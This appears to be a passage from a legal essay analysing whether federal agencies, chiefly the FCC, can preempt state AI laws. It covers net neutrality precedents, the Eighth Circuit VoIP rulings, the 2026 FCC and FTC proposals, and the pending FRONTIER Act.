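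Even if Williams was right, his argument would not carry over easily to AI, because it depends on Congress having let the FCC choose between heavy and light regulation of broadband. He stressed that the FCC could still return broadband to Title II, so it kept that power even while not using it. The Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling has since removed that option for broadband. The FCC never had a comparable power over AI, so it cannot claim protection for a decision not to use it.

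### Internet telephony and the policy of nonregulation

Supporters of preemption can also cite two decisions of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. Both concerned Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP), which carries telephone calls over the internet, and both allowed a federal policy of leaving the service unregulated to preempt state law.

The FCC set out the policy in its 2004 *Pulver Order*, which concerned Free World Dialup, an early internet calling service. It classified the service as an unregulated information service and said that "public-utility type regulation" by a state would almost certainly conflict with its policy of nonregulation. One of its reasons resembles an argument made in the AI debate. A small company could reach a global market by attaching a server to the internet, and the FCC thought that more than fifty sets of state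 and local rules would destroy that advantage.

In *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. FCC* (2007), the Eighth Circuit upheld an FCC order preempting state regulation of VoIP, although the FCC had not decided whether VoIP was an information service or a telecommunications service. The court accepted that VoIP providers had no practical way to locate subscribers and were not legally required to develop one just so that states could regulate intrastate calls. It added that any state regulation of an information service would conflict with the federal policy of not regulating such services. In *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), the Eighth Circuit itself classified VoIP as an information service, repeated its earlier statement about federal policy, and held that federal law preempted Minnesota's regulation.

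These cases are awkward for the attorneys general, who call AI "a classic information service" to show that the FCC cannot regulate it. If AI is an information service, a literal reading of *Charter* would preempt state AI laws throughout the Eighth Circuit.

The *Mozilla* majority replied that the court in the 2007 case had decided only whether the FCC's findings were arbitrary, not where the agency got its power. Williams conceded that legal authority "was not formally at issue" there. But this reply does not answer *Charter*, where the court held that federal policy displaced state law. A better answer is that both cases involved a state utility commission trying to regulate a telephone service, which is what the *Pulver Order* was meant to prevent. A law against deepfakes is not utility regulation, and even in the 2018 Order, the FCC let states keep their general laws on fraud and commercial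 dealings.

Justice Clarence Thomas raised a more basic objection when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Charter*, by then called *Lipschultz v. Charter Advanced Services*, on 21 October 2019, three weeks after *Mozilla*. As Spiwak (2020) recounts in *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services*, Thomas agreed that the case did not meet the Court's criteria for review, but he wrote separately, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, to question the Eighth Circuit's reasoning. The Supremacy Clause makes federal "Laws" supreme, and Thomas doubted that a policy, "let alone a policy of nonregulation", is a law. He thought such a policy was probably not final agency action, because it does not complete the agency's decision-making or fix anyone's rights or obligations. Even if it were, he thought only policies contained in a statute, or following necessarily from one, could preempt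 state law, because otherwise the executive branch could make law "by declining to act".

Thomas's reasoning goes further than *Mozilla*, because it would keep an agency's policy of nonregulation from preempting state law even when the agency had power over the subject. But only two justices took that view, in a case the Court declined to hear, so it isn't binding, and *Charter* remains precedent in the Eighth Circuit. A company that wanted to argue that a federal policy of nonregulation preempts a state AI law would therefore do well to sue there.

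### A federal disclosure standard

President Trump's executive order directs the FCC to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models "that preempts conflicting State laws". Such a standard could avoid the argument about nonregulation, because the FCC would be relying on an actual federal rule instead of asking courts to give effect to its own inaction. Williams said that kind of rule was missing in *Mozilla*, and Thomas found it missing in *Charter*.

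FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025) reports that Commissioner Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, gave senators two reasons in December 2025 to doubt that the FCC could preempt state AI laws. The first was that without a comprehensive federal framework "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt". A disclosure standard would partly answer that objection. The second was that the Communications Act does not discuss AI or authorize the FCC to preempt state laws on it. The FCC cannot fix that by writing a rule, because the standard could displace state law only if a statute authorized it, as one had authorized the cable standards in *City of New York*.

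The FCC's most plausible source of power may be section 257, which it used for the broadband disclosure rules. Williams noted that Congress placed this section in Title II but wrote it to apply across Titles I to VI, so the FCC can use it for at least some information services. The section deals with barriers that keep entrepreneurs and small businesses out of telecommunications and information services. If AI is an information service, the FCC could argue that it needs disclosures from AI developers to find such barriers. But this argument fits the purpose of the standard poorly. State laws such as SB 53 require the largest developers to explain how they manage serious risks, which has little to do with whether small companies can enter the market. A court would also hesitate to find authority over the AI industry in a section about small business.

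Even a valid standard would preempt less than its supporters want. It might displace state disclosure rules, especially if the FCC made its requirements the maximum as well as the minimum. It would not obviously conflict with state laws on deepfakes or on using AI to set rents, because a company could make every federal disclosure and still obey those laws.

### Fifty sets of rules

The practical complaint behind these legal theories is that companies cannot sensibly follow different AI rules in every state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 where Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made this case. He said states may define AI products differently, leaving developers unsure which laws apply to them. He also pointed to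 online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Small companies would bear the heaviest costs, and some services might withdraw from the most difficult states.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it does not measure what it costs companies to follow state laws. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, so the count better indicates legislators' interest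 in AI than the burden on business.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied on the panel that states are acting because Congress has not, and that their experiments give federal lawmakers examples to build on. He objected to a proposed three-year federal bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This concedes part of Schruers's argument, because the laws on frontier developers that industry most wants to replace are largely about catastrophic risks.

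Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC said Congress should match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption deal with direct clashes between state and federal law. That would give companies a common standard, but if two states made inconsistent demands on a subject the federal law did not cover, a company would still have to satisfy both.

Schruers is right that inconsistent rules are costly, and most of his opponents do not deny it. That is a reason for Congress to pass a law, but it does not show that Congress has already given the FCC power to act. The *Mozilla* majority told the FCC to take a similar complaint to Congress.

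Few supporters of preemption defend the FCC route in legal detail. Carr told senators he was "open-minded" about where the proceeding on a disclosure standard would lead. Commissioner Olivia Trusty said she was open to examining whether state AI laws interfere with the FCC's duties, Route Fifty reported. Spiwak's study is the most thorough by a supporter of preemption, and he advises against using the FCC.

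Spiwak thinks it "highly unlikely" that the FCC can preempt state AI laws under the existing statute. Section 253 removes barriers to entering the telecommunications business, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that companies use in every industry. His doubts carry extra weight because he wants a single national framework and warns of "Death by Fifty State Cuts". He was also on a brief supporting the FCC in *Mozilla*, as was James Dunstan of TechFreedom, who now likewise says that preemption must come from Congress.

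He also worries about what would happen if the FCC won. He writes that stretching the Communications Act to cover AI could lead to "a vast expansion of the FCC's powers", and that courts are unpredictable enough that this might happen. To defend the disclosure standard, the FCC would have to persuade a court that it may regulate AI developers, and a later FCC could use the same authority to impose much stricter rules. Successive commissions have already moved broadband in and out of Title II. Spiwak would rather have Congress write a preemption statute, and he wants it soon because he thinks the United States could lose its lead in AI if Congress delays.

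## How later rulings and the federal moves of 2026 bear on the dispute

### California's net neutrality law

The D.C. Circuit left open whether the FCC's deregulation of broadband could preempt a particular state law under ordinary conflict preemption. California's SB-822, passed in 2018, became the test case. It essentially re-enacted the FCC's 2015 net neutrality rules for customers in the state. Broadband trade associations sued to block the law, and the federal government sued separately. The parties agreed to wait for *Mozilla*, after which a district judge refused a preliminary injunction. A unanimous Ninth Circuit panel upheld that refusal in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022).

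The associations accepted that the FCC could no longer issue net neutrality rules, but argued that SB-822 conflicted with the policy behind the FCC's choice of Title I, which was that broadband does best under light regulation. They relied on *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield*, the tanker case that Senior Judge Williams had cited in his *Mozilla* dissent. But the official in *Ray* had left a power unused, whereas the FCC had given its power up, so the judges followed *Louisiana* and wrote that "only the invocation of federal regulatory authority can preempt state regulatory authority".

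The associations also argued that the FCC's surviving disclosure rule barred any further regulation of broadband. The judges disagreed. This matters for the AI disclosure standard that the FCC is to consider under President Trump's executive order, because a federal duty to disclose a practice does not by itself stop a state from restricting it.

The *Bonta* judges had more trouble with a 1994 Ninth Circuit decision that let the FCC preempt state rules on information services that telephone companies sold over their own lines. The FCC had stopped requiring the companies to run those services through separate operations, substituted cheaper safeguards, and barred states from requiring separation. The judges distinguished that case because the FCC had "adopted no relevant regulatory measures" on net neutrality. If the FCC adopted an AI standard, it could cite the 1994 decision in the Ninth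 Circuit, which includes California. But it would still have to show that the standard was lawful, and the 1994 safeguards applied to companies that controlled telephone lines, unlike AI developers.

*Bonta* is weaker support for *Mozilla* than it appears. The Ninth Circuit decided only that the associations were unlikely to win. Because neither side disputed that *Mozilla* was correct, the judges used it as a guide without examining whether it was. Judge Wallace wrote separately to warn against appealing preliminary rulings to learn what an appeals court thinks of the whole case.

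### New York's price caps

New York's Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 went further than California's law because it set prices. It requires internet providers to offer low-income households 25 megabits per second for at most $15 a month, or 200 megabits per second for at most $20. The state can exempt providers with 20,000 customers or fewer if the requirement would cause them unsustainable losses. A district judge blocked the law, but a divided Second Circuit panel reversed that decision in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024) after considering both field and conflict preemption.

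In arguing for field preemption, the trade groups first claimed that federal law leaves states no room to regulate interstate communications services, but on appeal they defended only a narrower claim about rates. The majority responded with the history of cable television. Many states regulated cable rates while cable was a lightly regulated Title I service, and in 1970 the Supreme Court affirmed a decision allowing Nevada to do so. When Congress later wanted to limit state control of cable rates, it wrote the limit into the statute. Congress may leave an industry free of both federal and state regulation, but the majority, quoting the Supreme Court, said it cannot do so "subtly". A claim that the Communications Act occupies the field of AI would be even harder to sustain, since the Act contains no scheme for regulating AI.

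On conflict preemption, the groups argued that the D.C. Circuit had struck down only an express ban on state laws and had left the order's implied effects alone. The district judge had accepted this argument, which was their best. The majority replied that the FCC's freedom to choose between Title I and Title II gave it no express power over the states and so could not give it an implied one. The majority also declined to treat the FCC's policy preferences as part of the classification, because the FCC had said its reading of the statute was sufficient grounds on its own. It was unsympathetic to the providers, several of which had lobbied for the Title I classification and now wanted to avoid its "foreseeable legal consequences".

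In *Louisiana* and *Mozilla*, the states could point to section 152(b), which denies the FCC power over intrastate service. That section did not help New York in *James*, because the Second Circuit found that the state's law regulates interstate service. New York won because Congress had not given the FCC power over broadband rates. A state defending an AI law would probably have to win on the same ground, so *James* is in this respect a closer precedent than *Mozilla*.

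Judge Sullivan dissented. He thought the court lacked jurisdiction because New York had agreed to the final judgment it was appealing. He also agreed with the providers that choosing Title I could itself preempt state law. Across the three appeals over the 2018 Order, seven of the nine judges have sided with the states on preemption. The Eighth Circuit's decisions on internet telephony still support preemption.

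### The end of judicial deference

The D.C. Circuit relied on the *Chevron* doctrine to uphold the FCC's classification of broadband. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, two months after *James*. Judges must now decide for themselves the best reading of a statute, even if the agency's reading is reasonable.

In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the Sixth Circuit set aside the FCC's recent order returning broadband to Title II. The court held that broadband is an information service under the statute because providers offer customers the capability to acquire, store and use information, rather than merely transmitting data as a "dumb pipe". It reached a similar result for mobile broadband and wrote that *Loper Bright* allowed it to "end the FCC's vacillations".

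None of this undermines the preemption ruling in *Mozilla*, which did not rest on deference. The FCC itself had tried to turn its discretion under *Chevron* into power over the states. The broadband industry made the same argument in *Bonta* and *James*, and the Second Circuit called it "Chevron-squared". Without *Chevron*, the argument lacks its premise. An FCC claim that Section 253 or Section 257 covers AI would also get no deference.

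The ruling removes the main premise of Williams's dissent, at least in courts that follow it. If the statute puts broadband in Title I, the FCC never had the choice that Williams wanted the states to respect. A later FCC could try Title II again and hope another circuit reads the statute differently, but that court would not defer to the FCC's interpretation.

The 2024 order also casts some doubt on Williams's view that the FCC could not combine Title II with light regulation, because the FCC declined in that order to apply most of Title II, including rate regulation. The Sixth Circuit ruled out that approach before the FCC could find out how much state law it would preempt.

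Supporters of preemption can draw a different argument from the Sixth Circuit's decision. Justice Thomas had objected that an agency's policy of nonregulation is not a law, but they could argue that the policy now comes from a statute if Congress itself kept broadband out of common-carrier regulation. The Sixth Circuit described a congressional finding, that the internet has flourished with little regulation, as a "command". But the court was deciding what the FCC could do, and a limit on the FCC need not limit the states. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected that inference in *Bonta*, because the provisions that bar common-carrier treatment do so only "under this chapter" of federal law and do not mention state authority. The argument is weaker still for AI, which the Act does not mention.

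### Which court would decide

*Mozilla* binds only the D.C. Circuit, and an FCC order on AI might never reach that court. If opponents file petitions in different circuits, a judicial panel selects one court at random to hear them all. That is how the net neutrality case came to the Sixth Circuit, which refused requests from the FCC and one of the challengers to transfer it to the D.C. Circuit. An AI order could go to the Eighth Circuit, where the FCC would have its most favorable precedents.

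The court is easier to predict when a lawsuit challenges a state law, since challengers usually sue in that state. *Bonta* would govern a challenge to California's SB 53, and *James* a challenge to a New York law. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) notes that the Ninth Circuit's decision also covers Washington and Oregon, which have their own net neutrality laws. Judges elsewhere may find these rulings persuasive but need not follow them. The choice of court would matter most for questions the Supreme Court did not settle in *Louisiana*, such as the effect of a policy of nonregulation.

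### The FCC in 2026

As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have opened the AI proceeding that the executive order called for. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, lists the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and antitrust agency. The list does not include a formal FCC proceeding on a national AI standard, which probably would have appeared there if the FCC had opened one.

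In 2025, the FCC asked about state AI laws in its wireline inquiry. It followed that inquiry with proposed rules on 25 June 2026, which all three commissioners approved (FCC, 2026). The rules would set a 120-day limit for permit decisions and tie local fees to a government's actual costs. *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), a detailed summary by Davis Wright Tremaine, mentions no proposal on AI laws. Commissioner Gomez brought up AI in her statement only as a reason to build networks quickly.

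The proposal has revived the *Mozilla* dispute, this time over state regulation of broadband rates. In a passage on networks that carry both telecommunications and other services, the FCC added "state rate regulation of broadband" as an example of what it would presume unlawful. New York's price caps are an obvious target. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports that a cable industry group told the FCC that the agency has the authority to stop states from regulating those rates.

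The FCC's legal position is better than it was in 2019 because Section 253 expressly empowers it to preempt. The agency tentatively concludes that the section applies whenever a company wants to build a network capable of carrying telecommunications, whatever else the company sells over it. On that view, a cap on broadband prices could violate the section by making the whole network too unprofitable to build. That might be true of some networks, but by presuming against every state price rule, the FCC would assume the harm in advance, much as it did in the Preemption Directive, even though a provider that must offer a $15 broadband plan can still sell telephone service.

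A broadband provider in a franchise dispute with a Minneapolis suburb made a similar request, asking the FCC to preempt the city's position. The city replied that courts have ruled that broadband is not a telecommunications service, according to Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*. This answer is strong if the provider sells only broadband, but less complete if the same lines also carry telephone service, which is why the FCC's theory of shared networks matters.

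Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, doubted that a rule preempting state requirements in bulk would survive *Loper Bright*. Section 253(d) tells the FCC to preempt the enforcement of "such statute, regulation, or legal requirement" once it has found a violation, and she read this as power to act case by case. She supported the proposal only as a request for comment. If she is right, the FCC also could not use Section 253 to preempt state AI laws as a category, which it suggested in 2025 it might do. It would have to identify each law and show how that law kept a company from offering telecommunications.

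The FCC accepted replies until 5 November (FCC, 2026). The outcome will be informative about AI, though more so if the FCC loses. If Section 253 does not reach the price of broadband, it is very unlikely to reach the safety practices of a company whose software merely travels over broadband. If the FCC wins, it will have shown only that it can protect companies that build networks, which most AI developers do not do.

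### Routes that avoid the FCC

With the FCC inactive on AI, the administration has pressured the states in other ways. Executive Order 14365 required the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The department cannot preempt those laws itself and has to persuade a court. *Mozilla* is irrelevant to claims that a state law violates the First Amendment or unduly burdens interstate commerce, because those claims rest on the Constitution and not on an agency's power. But if the department argues that a state law obstructs a federal agency's policy, the state can use *Mozilla* by analogy and ask where Congress gave the agency power over the subject, since an executive order cannot grant that power.

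The first ruling might have come from Colorado, where Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. The legislature rewrote the law before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, the new version is based on notice, and EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, since the legislature had amended the act before. But Colorado weakened the law without the federal government having to prove that federal law preempted it, and *Mozilla* does not protect states against that outcome.

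The executive order also puts financial pressure on states by making those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in the federal broadband program known as BEAD, the part not needed for building networks. *Mozilla* does not apply to this condition, because a state that turns down the money keeps its law. A state could still argue that Congress never authorized the condition, a related objection about agency power that falls under different case law. California is already in a similar dispute over net neutrality. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reports that the state has told the agency running the program that it will take its $1.8 billion but does not believe it must stop enforcing its net neutrality law, SB-822. The law's opponents failed to defeat it in *Bonta* but may get further through a grant agreement.

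The FTC's proposal is the closest parallel to the FCC's plan. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to invite comments on a draft policy statement that treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Under the draft's deception theory, a developer that alters its model's outputs to satisfy a state law without clearly telling users could violate federal consumer protection principles, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026).

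EPIC told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. *Mozilla* supports that objection only by an imperfect analogy, because the FCC had no power over the conduct it wanted to free from state regulation, whereas the FTC can already act against AI companies that deceive consumers. Opponents would do better to argue that there is no conflict. If the problem is undisclosed changes, a developer can obey both laws by making the change the state requires and disclosing it. A policy statement is also a poor basis for preemption, for the reason Justice Thomas gave about policies that are not laws. The *Mozilla* majority insisted that a court has to look at a particular state law to find a conflict, so the FTC cannot settle the matter with a general statement.

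*Mozilla* does not limit Congress. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors, and control over what they buy.

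The bill may change before it passes. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and in a summary published on 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. That would give California a good chance of keeping any part of SB 53 that is stricter than the federal standard. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. If Congress gave that job to an agency, it would have the delegated power that the FCC lacked in *Mozilla*, and states would have to argue about how the agency used that power.
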